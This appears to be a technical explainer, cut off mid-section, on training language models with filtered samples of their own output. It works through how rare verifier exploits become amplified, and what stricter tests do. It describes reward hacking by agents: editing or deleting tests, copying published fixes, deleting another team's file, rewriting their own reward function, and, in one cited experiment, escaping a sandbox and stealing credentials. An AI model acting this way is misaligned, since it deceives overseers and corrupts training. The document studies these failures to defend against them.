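# Safeguards against locking in rare exploits when models are trained on their own filtered samples

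## How models are trained on filtered samples of their own output

Filtered-sample training improves a language model using its own answers. A developer has the model attempt many problems several times each, keeps the attempts that pass a check, and trains the model further to imitate them. Most papers call this rejection sampling fine-tuning, and an older name is expert iteration. The method suits mathematics, programming and work with software tools because a program can often check those answers without a person reading them. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" for tuning models to preferences.

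The weak point is that the check sometimes passes a wrong answer, which training then treats as correct. Even if the model produced that answer only once in a thousand tries, training on it makes the model more likely to produce it again.

### The four steps

One round of the method goes like this:

1. The developer draws k answers from the model to each prompt (the text that sets the problem). The number k is the sampling budget. Because the model picks its words partly at random, the k answers differ. According to Lambert, successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 answers per prompt, or more.
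2. A verifier accepts or rejects each answer. It may be a program that runs tests or compares the final result with a known one, a second model that gives a score, or a person. The share of answers to a prompt that it accepts is the pass rate.
3. The developer chooses which of the accepted answers go into the training data. These are the retained samples. Some developers keep everything that passed, others only one or two answers per prompt.
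4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the retained samples with the cross-entropy loss, the same loss that teaches a model from human-written examples. It raises the probability of each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in the retained answer. Rejected answers play no part, and the loss takes no account of how unlikely the model was to write the answer in the first place.

The developer can stop there or use the improved model to generate data for another round. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, found that the gains tailed off after a couple of rounds. But any habit the model picks up in round one, good or bad, also appears more often in the samples for round two.

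### What the different versions keep

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), one of several named versions of the method, generated a single answer per problem by choosing the model's most probable token at each point, and kept the answer if the final result was right. If it was wrong, *STaR* gave the model the right result as a hint, asked for new reasoning, and kept that reasoning if it arrived at the result. It then left the hint out of the training example, as if the model had solved the problem unaided. A trick that the model uses once in a thousand random samples would seldom appear in the single-answer step, because choosing the most probable tokens usually produces a different answer. Sampling many answers at random for each problem exposes rare behaviour, both good and bad.

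Rejection sampling fine-tuning originally meant sampling answers at random, keeping the correct ones and stopping after one round, but people now use the name for the whole family of methods. ReST-EM (Singh et al.) repeats the cycle, keeps accepted answers up to a cap per problem, and restarts training each round from the base model (the model before the first round). RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) works through small batches of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring answer to each. With a pass-or-fail verifier, this usually means keeping whatever passed.

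Best-of-n selection also filters a model's samples but involves no training. The developer samples n answers, scores them, and gives the user the highest-scoring one. If that answer is a trick, the user gets a bad answer, but the model doesn't change.

### Why developers use it

Developers train models on filtered samples of their own output mostly because it is easy. Anyone who can fine-tune a model already has the code for the last step, fine-tuning on the filtered samples, and the sampling can run separately from the training. The main alternative is reinforcement learning with a policy gradient, which samples from the current model and raises the probability of rewarded answers. It needs fresh samples throughout training, and some versions, such as the widely used PPO, train a second network alongside the first.

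RAFT, the simple method, also comes close to more complex methods in accuracy. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared it with PPO and with GRPO, the policy-gradient method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO scores each answer against the average for its prompt, so the model learns from failures as well as successes. RAFT and GRPO used the same collection of mathematics problems and sampled four answers per prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math started at an average of 23.6% on three mathematics benchmarks. RAFT raised this to 52.3%, PPO to 52.5% and GRPO to 56.3%. RAFT++, a variant of RAFT that adds two corrections used in policy-gradient methods, reached 56.1%.

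The order was similar on a smaller Llama model, with RAFT at 25.9%, RAFT++ at 27.6% and GRPO at 28.4%. RAFT-style training improved faster than GRPO over the first 100 to 200 iterations and then fell behind, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to a rapid loss of variety in the model's answers. The four-point gap between plain RAFT and GRPO on the larger model is real, and both models are small and were tested on one kind of task. Still, RAFT did well for a method that discards every failed answer.

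Developers were still using the method in 2026, in quite different ways. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, by Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), calls it a standard method for training agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. In software repair, it means dropping every run whose patch fails the tests. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a paper on agents that respond while the user is still talking, describes a loop that uses a purely automatic check, without a second model as judge. One round raised the score on ordinary turn-by-turn conversations from 51.5% to 63.5%.

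The model report *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a larger operation for a model that perceives and acts in physical spaces. Its developers first improved a model by reinforcement learning, then sampled four answers per query. They filtered these for a correct result, sound reasoning and agreement among the four. They then trained a fresh model on the remaining examples, about a million, in a single round.

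*Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on models for weather reporting, keeps at most two full-credit attempts per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter text. This rule makes sense when the attempts are honest. But an exploit is often quicker than the real solution, so when both get full credit, a rule like this could select the exploit.

### Exploits and false positives

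Suppose a developer asks a model to repair a function so that a failing test passes. The model could fix the bug, or it could delete the line in the test file that compares the function's output with the correct value. The test passes either way, so a verifier that checks only the test result accepts both answers.

Deleting the comparison is an exploit, a way to get a sample accepted without doing the task. Much of the literature calls this reward hacking. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of OpenAI's o3-mini, which learned during training to modify test cases instead of fixing bugs.

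A false positive is any wrong answer that the verifier accepts, even if no trick is involved. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A repair, for example, might handle every case in the test but crash on a case the test omits. In mathematics, a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Singh and colleagues saw a substantial increase in such solutions when they tried the hints from STaR in preliminary experiments.

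Exploits are probably worse for a model to imitate than honest mistakes. An honest mistake tends to be specific to one problem, whereas deleting the comparison from a test works on almost any programming task where the model can edit the test file.

### Two prompts

In a hypothetical example, a developer draws 64 samples for each of two prompts. On prompt A, the model succeeds honestly half the time and exploits the verifier once in 1,000 samples on average. On prompt B, it never succeeds honestly but exploits the verifier at the same rate. For simplicity, the example assumes the verifier makes no other mistakes.

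| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest successes per sample | 1 in 2 | none |
| Exploits per sample | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Honest successes to expect in 64 samples | 32 | 0 |
| Chance of at least one exploit in 64 samples | about 6% | about 6% |
| Share of the retained samples if one exploit appears | about 3% | 100% |

Most of the time, neither prompt yields an exploit, and prompt B adds nothing to the training data. An exploit turns up about one time in sixteen. If it comes from prompt A, the model is also trained on about thirty honest solutions to that prompt, whereas an exploit from prompt B is the only solution to that prompt in the training data.

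Although the verifier in this example rejects 99.9% of wrong answers on prompt B, every answer it accepts there is an exploit. A training set with a thousand prompts like B would contain exploits for about 62 of them and no honest solutions. Developers most want new successes on hard problems, but an apparent success is also most likely to be false on those problems.

### Why a few exploits matter

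One reason to take even a few dozen bad examples in a large training set seriously is that current models cheat, some of them very often. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A news report on the same test, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds figures of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

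Even the lowest of these rates is eight times the rate of one in 1,000 for prompts A and B. The comparison is loose because Gray Swan counts more than tricks against a verifier. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was assigned to free space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different benchmark, although the two models were indistinguishable on Gray Swan's test. In one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate dropped to 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. A low score on a public test may therefore be a poor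 guide to how often a model would cheat during training.

The other reason is that exploits spread beyond the tasks where a model learned them. Taylor and colleagues built 1,073 short dialogues in which the assistant games a stated measure of quality, for instance by writing code that passes a few tests and does nothing else. The tasks were low-stakes, and a filter removed harmful or dishonest content. Four models fine-tuned on the dialogues went on to exploit new kinds of scoring, and they preferred a careless grader when they could choose their own. One of them tried to hack a chess game in 94% of runs. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to scoring, such as writing fantasies about dictatorship and trying to copy its own weights in shutdown tests.

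This experiment is closer to filtered-sample training than most work on reward hacking because it used plain supervised fine-tuning, but the examples came from another model, GPT-4o, and the tasks were simpler than those that models exploit in real training. Training on the coding tasks alone did not produce the broader misbehaviour in GPT-4.1, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who filters only code. But both effects persisted when Taylor and colleagues heavily diluted the exploits with ordinary dialogues. Exploits in a filtered training set are normally diluted in the same way, though one exploit among thousands of honest answers may be a smaller share than any they tested.

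*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that supports the same conclusion. The researchers put a model the size of Anthropic's Opus through large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 training environments they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. The starting model never launched an unauthorised attack. The trained model seemed well behaved when there was no sign of a grader, so ordinary testing could easily miss the damage. Because the experiment used reinforcement learning with a high rate of exploits, it cannot show how much harm a handful of retained samples would do.

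A safeguard can reduce the number of exploits that enter the training data, or it can make the influence of those that do enter depend on how rarely the model produced them. Policy gradients have the second property, called probability weighting, because an answer's expected effect on the update is proportional to its probability. Training on filtered samples can lose this property. A better test might halve the number of exploits that come from prompts like B, but each remaining exploit would still be the only example the model sees for its prompt.

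## How a rare success comes to count as much as a common one

Filtered-sample training initially weights successes by how likely the model is to produce them, as a policy gradient does, but it loses this weighting as training continues. On the first training step, an exploit that the model produces once in 1,000 samples has, on average, a thousandth of the influence of an answer the model always gives. By the end of training, it can have as much influence as any other retained sample, and on a prompt with no honest successes it can become the only answer the model gives. Ordinary choices remove the weighting: training on the same data many times, giving every prompt equal weight, keeping one answer per prompt, or sampling until something passes.

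### The first step is a policy gradient step

For a single prompt, π(y) is the probability that the model gives the answer y, and R(y) is the verifier's decision, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The pass rate p is the sum of π(y) over the answers the verifier accepts. Training makes an answer more likely by moving the model's parameters along ∇ log π(y), the gradient of the answer's log-probability.

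1. The cross-entropy loss on a retained answer moves the parameters along ∇ log π(y). No factor in front of it depends on how rare the answer was.
2. If the developer draws k answers and keeps everything that passes, the total push divided by k is (1/k) Σ R(yᵢ) ∇ log π(yᵢ). Rejected answers have R = 0 and drop out.
3. Each draw produces the answer y with probability π(y). Averaged over many repetitions, the push is therefore Σ π(y) R(y) ∇ log π(y), summed over all possible answers.
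4. Because π(y) ∇ log π(y) equals ∇π(y), the sum is just ∇p, the gradient of the pass rate.

This is exactly the update of REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient, without a baseline. A baseline is an average reward that most versions subtract from each reward to reduce noise. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) uses the same identity to show that REINFORCE does gradient ascent on the pass rate itself.

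The weighting comes in at the third step, entirely from the sampling, because a rare answer seldom gets into the data. In the running example, the exploits on prompts A and B each have an expected weight of 0.001.

Ordinary fine-tuning code averages over the retained samples rather than all the samples the developer drew. In a mixed dataset, this multiplies every push by the same number, as a higher learning rate would, and doesn't change the balance between answers. But if every prompt in the dataset is like B, that number is large. A thousand such prompts yield about 64 exploits from 64,000 draws, so averaging over the 64 retained samples instead of all 64,000 makes the push 1,000 times as strong.

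### Training on the same samples again

After the first step, filtered-sample training updates the changed model on the same data, including the copy of the exploit it already has. A policy gradient method would instead draw new samples, and the exploit would have to turn up again before it could be reinforced again. On prompt B, at 64 samples a batch, that takes about 16 batches on average.

Singh and colleagues describe this as the key difference between ReST-EM and standard reinforcement learning. They derive ReST-EM from expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between working out a target distribution with the model held fixed and fitting the model to that target. With a pass-or-fail verifier the target is

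q(y) = π_old(y) R(y) / p_old

or, in words, the old model's distribution conditioned on acceptance. Rejected answers get zero probability. Accepted answers keep their proportions to one another, and dividing by the old pass rate scales them up until they sum to one.

On prompt A, filtering raises the probability of the exploit from 0.1% to 0.2%, because the verifier rejects about half of the model's answers and the probability of each remaining answer roughly doubles. On prompt B, filtering raises it from 0.1% to 100%, because the exploit is the only answer the verifier accepts.

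Those figures assume unlimited samples. With 64 samples, an exploit that turns up on prompt A is one of about 33 retained answers, so its target share for that prompt is 3%, about 15 times what it should be. Most prompts like A yield no exploit, so the average over many of them is still 0.2%. Averaging doesn't correct the target for prompts like B, because the exploit's share is 100% wherever it appears, and the prompts where it doesn't appear contribute no honest data to offset it.

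*RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on why reinforcement learning makes models forget less, proves that each policy-gradient update is a gradient step towards the conditioned distribution, which is also the target of filtered-sample training. Policy-gradient training takes one step and then recomputes the target from new samples. Filtered-sample training keeps the old target, and the number of passes limits how close it gets.

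Developers rarely fit the data completely. Singh and colleagues stop fine-tuning when the reward on a validation set stops improving, which limits ordinary overfitting. But if the same verifier scores the validation set, an exploit that works there too will raise the reward, and training will continue.

### Equal weight for every prompt

Easy prompts produce most of the accepted answers, so developers often balance the data to keep those prompts from dominating. Singh and colleagues, for example, drew 32 answers per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, then kept at most 10 for each. A cap of 10 discards about 22 of the 32 honest successes on prompt A but keeps the single exploit on prompt B.

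Giving every prompt equal weight goes further in the same direction. The accepted answers to a prompt share a total weight of 1, however many there are. In the formula, the developer divides by the number of accepted answers instead of the number drawn. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out what this small change does. The average gradient over accepted answers turns out to be the gradient of log p, and

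∇ log p = (1/p) ∇p.

So for any one prompt, the update has the same direction as the policy gradient and is 1/p times as large. Since k samples may contain no success, the factor is actually (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p, where the numerator is the chance that at least one answer passes. With 64 samples, the factor is about 2 for prompt A and 62 for prompt B. Davis and Recht reach the same result: averaging the accepted answers is gradient ascent on a function close to the logarithm of the pass rate. Sampling until a set number of answers pass is gradient ascent on the logarithm itself, with a factor of 1/p, or 1,000 for prompt B.

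*ANCORA* (2026), a self-play method for training models to reason, uses this kind of averaging and gives a smaller example, in which a single success among eight samples gets eight times the weight it would get under REINFORCE.

The next table applies several rules to the running example and shows the expected weight on the exploit at the first training step. The expectation includes cases in which no exploit turns up.

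| How the developer uses the accepted answers | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 64 draws | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Average over the accepted answers only | 0.002 | 0.062 |
| Keep one accepted answer at random | 0.002 | 0.062 |
| Keep the shortest accepted answer, if the exploit is always shortest | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Sample until one answer passes | 0.002 | 1 |

Probability weighting can fail among the answers to one prompt or across prompts, and the table shows the two separately. Averaging over the accepted answers preserves the weighting within prompt A, where honest successes together still count 500 times as much as the exploit. But it mostly removes the weighting across prompts. The exploit on prompt B now counts 31 times as much as the exploit on prompt A, although the model produces both equally often.

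Keeping only the shortest successful answer to each prompt also discards information about how often each kind of answer occurred. An exploit that appears once among 32 honest successes becomes the prompt's only training example if it is the shortest. Zephyrus-R1's selection rule is a milder version of this. Removing duplicates can have a similar effect, because it can reduce thirty similar honest answers to a few.

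Drawing more samples makes the problem worse for prompt B. Increasing the number of draws from 64 to 640 raises the chance of catching at least one exploit from 6% to 47%, and under equal weighting the exploit's expected weight rises with it. The figure for prompt A stays at 0.002. With REINFORCE, extra samples only reduce noise, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* points out, but with averaging over successes they change what the training optimizes. Developers who draw extra samples for their hardest problems are therefore moving towards the bottom row of the table.

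Common policy-gradient methods also give rare successes some extra weight. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which in theory multiplies a prompt's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is its success rate. For prompt B, that would be 32. With only 64 samples, Davis and Recht's finite-sample formula gives about 8 for prompt B and 2 for prompt A. GRPO therefore favours prompt B by a factor of about 4, compared with 31 for averaging over accepted answers and 500 for sampling until something passes.

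### How quickly a retained exploit takes over

The averages above include the 94% of cases in which prompt B yields nothing, but once an exploit is in the training data, its rarity no longer protects the model.

Suppose a model has only two possible outcomes, producing the exploit with probability p and a rejected answer otherwise, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and the logit z is a single number that training adjusts. Cross-entropy training on the retained exploit raises z at a rate of 1 − p, while the policy gradient raises it at a rate of p(1 − p) on average. When p is 0.001, these rates are 0.999 and 0.000999.

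The time needed to get from p = 0.001 to p = 0.5 follows by integrating the reciprocal of each rate over z:

- For cross-entropy, the integral of 1/(1 − p) is z + e^z, and the answer is about 8 units of training.
- For the policy gradient, the integral of 1/(p(1 − p)) is 2z + e^z − e^(−z), and the answer is about 1,013 units.

Under the policy gradient, nearly all of the time is spent while the exploit is still rare. Raising its probability from 0.1% to 1% takes about 905 units, compared with a little over 2 under cross-entropy. An exploit that becomes common for any other reason will therefore spread quickly under a policy gradient too. Both methods eventually converge on the exploit. Davis and Recht note that every objective in this family has its best value when the model puts all its probability on answers the verifier accepts, which on prompt B means the exploit. Probability weighting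 delays this, which may give the developer time to notice the exploit or the model time to learn to solve the problem honestly.

An image classifier shows the same slow start in practice. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in which the classifier earned a reward of 1 for picking the right label and 0 otherwise. An untrained classifier picks the right one of 1,000 labels about once in 1,000 tries, the same rate as the exploit. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress even with very many samples per image, while cross-entropy training on the correct labels improved the classifier steadily.

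The ratio between the two rates in the two-outcome model is always 1/p, and the same ratio holds in general. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the fine-tuning gradient for a fixed answer y* as an average over the model's own samples:

∇ log π(y*) = average over y drawn from π of [ 1{y = y*} / π(y) ] ∇ log π(y)

The term 1{y = y*} is 1 when the sample y matches the training answer y* and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning on an answer is thus the same as a policy gradient that rewards only that answer and divides the reward by its probability. For an answer with probability 0.001, this multiplies the reward by 1,000.

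This fits the earlier result that the first step equals a plain policy gradient. An answer with probability 0.001 has a one in 1,000 chance of turning up on each draw and a multiplier of 1,000 if it does, so the two cancel on average. Once sampling is done, the answer is either in the data with its full multiplier or absent.

Wu and colleagues describe the resulting gradients as excessively large. They propose dynamic fine-tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability to cancel the effect. "Large" is slightly misleading here, because the cross-entropy push never exceeds 1 in the two-outcome model. The problem is that this push does not shrink when the answer is rare, whereas the policy gradient's does.

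Real answers are long, so any exact sequence of tokens is very unlikely, even for a routine solution. The one in 1,000 in the running example is the combined probability of all the ways of carrying out the exploit. Much of that rarity probably comes from a few tokens, such as those where the model opens the test file instead of the source file. After that, deleting the comparison may be easy to predict. Cross-entropy pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, and therefore on the decision to cheat.

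Further rounds compound the effect. Suppose the first round retains exploits for about 62 of 1,000 prompts like B. If training on those exploits raises the exploit rate on all 1,000 prompts from 0.1% to 1%, the second round retains exploits for about 474 of the prompts.

### What happens to rejected answers

Many policy gradients also push rejected answers down, which filtered-sample training never does. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, set out the updates side by side. Let ∇₁ be the average gradient over a prompt's accepted answers, ∇₀ the average over its rejected answers, and r the share accepted in the batch:

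- REINFORCE without a baseline moves the model along r ∇₁.
- RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others, uses r(1 − r)(∇₁ − ∇₀), apart from a constant close to 1.
- GRPO uses √(r(1 − r)) (∇₁ − ∇₀).

Filtered-sample training with equal weight per prompt uses only ∇₁. If one answer in 64 passes, that answer's gradient is multiplied by 1/64 in REINFORCE and RLOO, by about 1/8 in GRPO, and by 1 in filtered-sample training.

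The lack of a downward push on failed attempts matters most for tricks that often fail. Suppose a verifier catches a certain trick nine times in ten, on a prompt the model otherwise solves half the time. RLOO raises the probability of the one attempt that got through and lowers the probability of the nine that did not, which on balance discourages the trick. Filtered-sample training copies the attempt that got through and discards the other nine. The honest successes in the data partly offset this, because probabilities must sum to one, so making honest answers more likely takes probability away from everything else, including failed tricks.

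On prompt B, making rejected answers less likely would not help, because all 63 of them are honest attempts that fell short. RLOO and GRPO would train the model to make honest attempts less often, as well as to use the exploit more. When no answer passes, standard GRPO and RLOO do not update the model, and neither does filtered-sample training.

### Why developers may want rare successes to count more

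Losing probability weighting helps when the verifier is right. A correct solution to a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts is valuable, but a plain policy gradient hardly learns from it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing by the number of successes for this reason. On a task of a million different mazes, a small model trained this way with 4 samples per maze beat one trained by RLOO with 128. On mathematics, the method matched or outperformed GRPO on all four main benchmarks with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. At best, it needed about a twentieth as many samples as GRPO to find a correct answer, assuming a perfect verifier to pick it out.

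Heckel and colleagues also find a benefit, though a narrower one, from giving more weight to prompts with low pass rates. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on number puzzles rose from about 2.5% to about 80%, compared with 74% under RLOO and GRPO. The extra weight made no noticeable difference for models that began at 30% to 40% on mathematics problems.

Restoring probability weighting everywhere would give up some of these gains. But the 1/p factor upweights rare exploits as well as rare insights, and rare successes are more likely to be false than common ones. Keeping the factor is probably worth the risk on mathematics problems with known numerical answers, but it looks much worse on software tasks where the model can edit the tests.

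### Experiments with exploitable tasks

The calculations are predictions for a single prompt in a simplified model. A few experiments have tested how filtered-sample training affects real models when the verifier accepts exploits.

In 2024, researchers ran 15 rounds of expert iteration on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now outdated model, using four sets of multiple-choice tasks that rewarded bad behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's opinion. In each round, the model gave five answers per prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 100 highest-scoring answers from each set. The rate of exploits on four other tasks rose 2.6-fold on average, with increases ranging from 1 percentage point on a task about sorting email to 19 points on a task about choosing between two programs. The trained model also reasoned more often about how someone would grade its answer. The experiment shows that exploits spread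 to new tasks, but it provides little evidence about rare exploits because every training prompt was exploitable and the exploits were easy to find.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, worked with much rarer exploits. They gave GPT-4o-mini a series of tasks that grew harder to cheat on, starting with ones where it could cheat by agreeing with a user's philosophical views or flattering bad poetry. In two later tasks, the model had to check a list of preparations for an experiment. Some of the preparations had not been done, but the model could score well only by reporting that the list was complete. After each task, the researchers fine-tuned the model on its successful attempts before moving on to the next. They used the final task, in which the model could rewrite its own reward function, only for testing.

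With ordinary sampling, two of the three runs ended early because the model produced fewer than ten exploits on the first checklist task. In the third run, it produced 19. Before that stage of training, the model exploited this task in about 0.2% of attempts. The researchers fine-tuned it on the 19 examples for five passes and tested it on the second checklist task, which differed only in how the file presented the list. The exploit rate on that second task rose from about 1% to 85%.

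This experiment is the closest match in the literature to prompt B. The task had a single prompt, no honest answer could pass, and training on a few retained samples made a rare behaviour the usual one. But it was a single run on a small model that had already trained on easier kinds of dishonesty.

McKee-Reid and colleagues then made the search for exploits more effective. After a failed attempt, the model saw its score, wrote a reflection on how to do better and tried again, up to five times. The successful attempt went into the training data. GPT-4o-mini had never exploited the second checklist task in 10,000 independent attempts. With reflection (and more attempts allowed), it did so in 2% of sequences, and some of the other models did so in as many as 97%. An answer that doesn't appear in 10,000 tries very likely has a probability below one in 3,000, so by the identity above, fine-tuning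 on it carries a multiplier in the thousands.

In two of the three runs that used reflection, the final model sometimes rewrote its own reward function, which never happened with ordinary sampling. This behavior was still very rare, and three small runs per method are too few to measure the difference well. The tasks were also extreme, because only exploits could reach the passing score. Most real training sets contain far more prompts like A.

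More recent evidence is less one-sided. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in specific ways, including reward hacking and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's wrong answer). They then fine-tuned each model again on its own outputs, using several methods that favour consistent answers. An additional test was close to filtered-sample training. The model generated several answers to each prompt, a separate reward model picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on that answer.

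Reward hacking fell in 13 of 20 runs, by 6 percentage points on average, although it should have increased if filtering always amplified exploits. Chance could easily explain this result. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of the 20 runs, but its average increase was just 1.5 points.

The filter may have had little to do with the fall in reward hacking. When Africa and Mani fine-tuned the models on one unfiltered answer per prompt, reward hacking fell in 14 of 20 runs, by 7 points on average. They also prove that picking the highest-scoring answer increases bad behaviour if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, and reduces it if they are less likely to be. In most of their tests, the score was almost unrelated to the behaviour, whereas on prompt B the relationship is perfect because the verifier accepts only the exploit. Africa and Mani's models were also hacking in about three quarters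 of test cases before the second round of training, so these exploits were already common.

Model size may also matter. When Africa and Mani applied their five methods of selecting or rewriting outputs to two 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all 10 runs, by 23 points on average. They ran each combination only once and call the result exploratory. They suggest that larger models carry out exploits more coherently, so the behaviour survives training that disrupts a smaller model's clumsier attempts.

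## Stricter tests of the final result

A stricter test keeps more exploits out of the training data, but it doesn't weaken the ones that still pass. It helps least on hard prompts, where legitimate successes are so rare that false positives can outnumber them even when the verifier rarely errs.

### What developers can tighten

The simplest change is to add test cases. Many collections of programming problems have too few tests, or tests that are too easy. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of programs that pass the tests in APPS, an older collection, are wrong. To generate harder tests, a language model describes flawed solutions to a problem, such as brute force, and then writes code that produces inputs on which those solutions would fail or run too slowly.

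Extra tests add little if they all check for the same mistakes. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that tests written by language models mostly target the kinds of errors these models make, and often miss bugs in human-written programs. A model that misreads a problem may write tests based on the same misreading.

Developers can also hide some of the tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating on programming problems, holds back a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to 10, without the agent's knowledge. A program that has memorised the visible answers will probably fail the hidden cases. A genuine attempt at the problem can fail them too, so *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, doesn't count such a failure as proof of a hack. A filter can still reject both programs, because both are wrong.

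An agent can tamper with the testing process even when the tests are hidden. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a training method for software agents, deals with this by never testing the agent's own working copy. When the agent finishes, the evaluator extracts the agent's changes to the source code, applies them to a fresh copy of the project, adds the hidden tests and runs them. Deleting a comparison from a test file therefore has no effect on the result.

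Tests of the result cannot catch exploits that produce correct code. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a model report, describes agents that were supposed to repair a bug but instead looked up the published fix, for instance by installing a newer release of the same package and copying from it. Developers can make this harder by restricting what the agent can reach. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), another model report, describes cleaning the project's version history, blocking access to existing solutions, and excluding confirmed cases of cheating from the training data.

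### How many accepted answers are false

A low false-positive rate doesn't guarantee that most accepted answers are right. Suppose the model solves a prompt correctly with probability a, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and a share e of the wrong ones. Of all the answers sampled, a share a is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − a)e is wrong and accepted. The false share of the accepted answers is therefore

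(1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e).

| True success rate a | e = 1% | e = 0.1% | e = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |
| never | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the false share from about 1% to 0.1% on a prompt that the model solves half the time. On a prompt that it solves once in 1,000 attempts, the same improvement reduces the false share only from about 91% to 50%. Reducing it to 1% would require a verifier that accepts about one in 100,000 wrong answers. On prompt B, which the model never solves, every accepted answer is wrong, however strict the test is.

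Stricter tests greatly reduce the number of false answers on hard prompts. Suppose a developer draws 64 samples for each of 1,000 prompts that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, and keeps one accepted answer per prompt. With a false-positive rate of 1%, about 507 prompts yield an answer, and about 461 of those answers are false. At 0.1%, about 120 prompts yield an answer. This removes about 400 false answers, which is worth a good deal of effort, but about 60 of the remaining 120 answers are still false.

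A stricter test may also reject some correct answers. If it accepts only a share t of them, the a in the denominator becomes a × t. A test that halves the false-positive rate but also rejects half of the correct answers leaves the false share unchanged and halves the amount of data.

A stricter test doesn't reduce the weight of an exploit that still passes, and it can increase it. If the developer keeps one accepted answer per prompt, removing other false positives makes the exploit more likely to be the one kept. In the example with 1,000 hard prompts, an exploit that passes both versions of the test has about 30% more expected weight under the stricter one. If the developer samples until something passes, the exploit has 5.5 times as much, because sampling goes on for longer.

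### False positives on real problems

He et al. measured how the share of accepted programs that are wrong changes with problem difficulty. They took 1,253 problems from programming competitions, sampled 10 programs per problem from each of three models, and compared the verdicts of several test suites with the official verdicts. The following table shows this share for two of the models, both now outdated. TACO is an earlier dataset.

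| Model and tests | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, TACO tests | 4% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, new tests | 5% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, TACO tests | 0.2% | 37% |
| GPT-4o, new tests | 0.8% | 18% |

These results fit the formula. The new tests are much better on the hardest problems, but nearly half of the programs they accept from the weaker model are wrong. Under either test suite, a smaller share of the stronger model's accepted programs is wrong, as expected if it solves more of the problems. That share will rise again when developers give the model harder problems, which they generally do as models improve.

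He and colleagues also tested filtered-sample training by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on three sets of its own answers. Each set had about 5,000 answers, one per problem. The first contained answers that passed the new tests, the second answers that failed them, and the third answers chosen at random. The original model solved 38.5% of 105 held-out problems on a single try. All three fine-tuned versions did worse, scoring 36.0% after training on passing answers, 34.0% on failing answers and 32.8% on random ones. With ten tries per problem, training on passing answers raised the score from 56.2% to 60.0%, while training on failing answers lowered it slightly.

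This experiment is weak support for careful filtering. Some of the differences are probably noise, because the test is so small that one problem changes the score by about one percentage point, and because random answers did worse than failing ones, which should not happen. The experiment also compared passing answers with failing ones, but a developer choosing a test suite needs to know how much a stricter filter improves on a looser one.

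### Random and systematic errors

Reinforcement learning tolerates noisy verifiers when their errors occur at random. Developers who overlook this condition may conclude that stricter tests are unnecessary.

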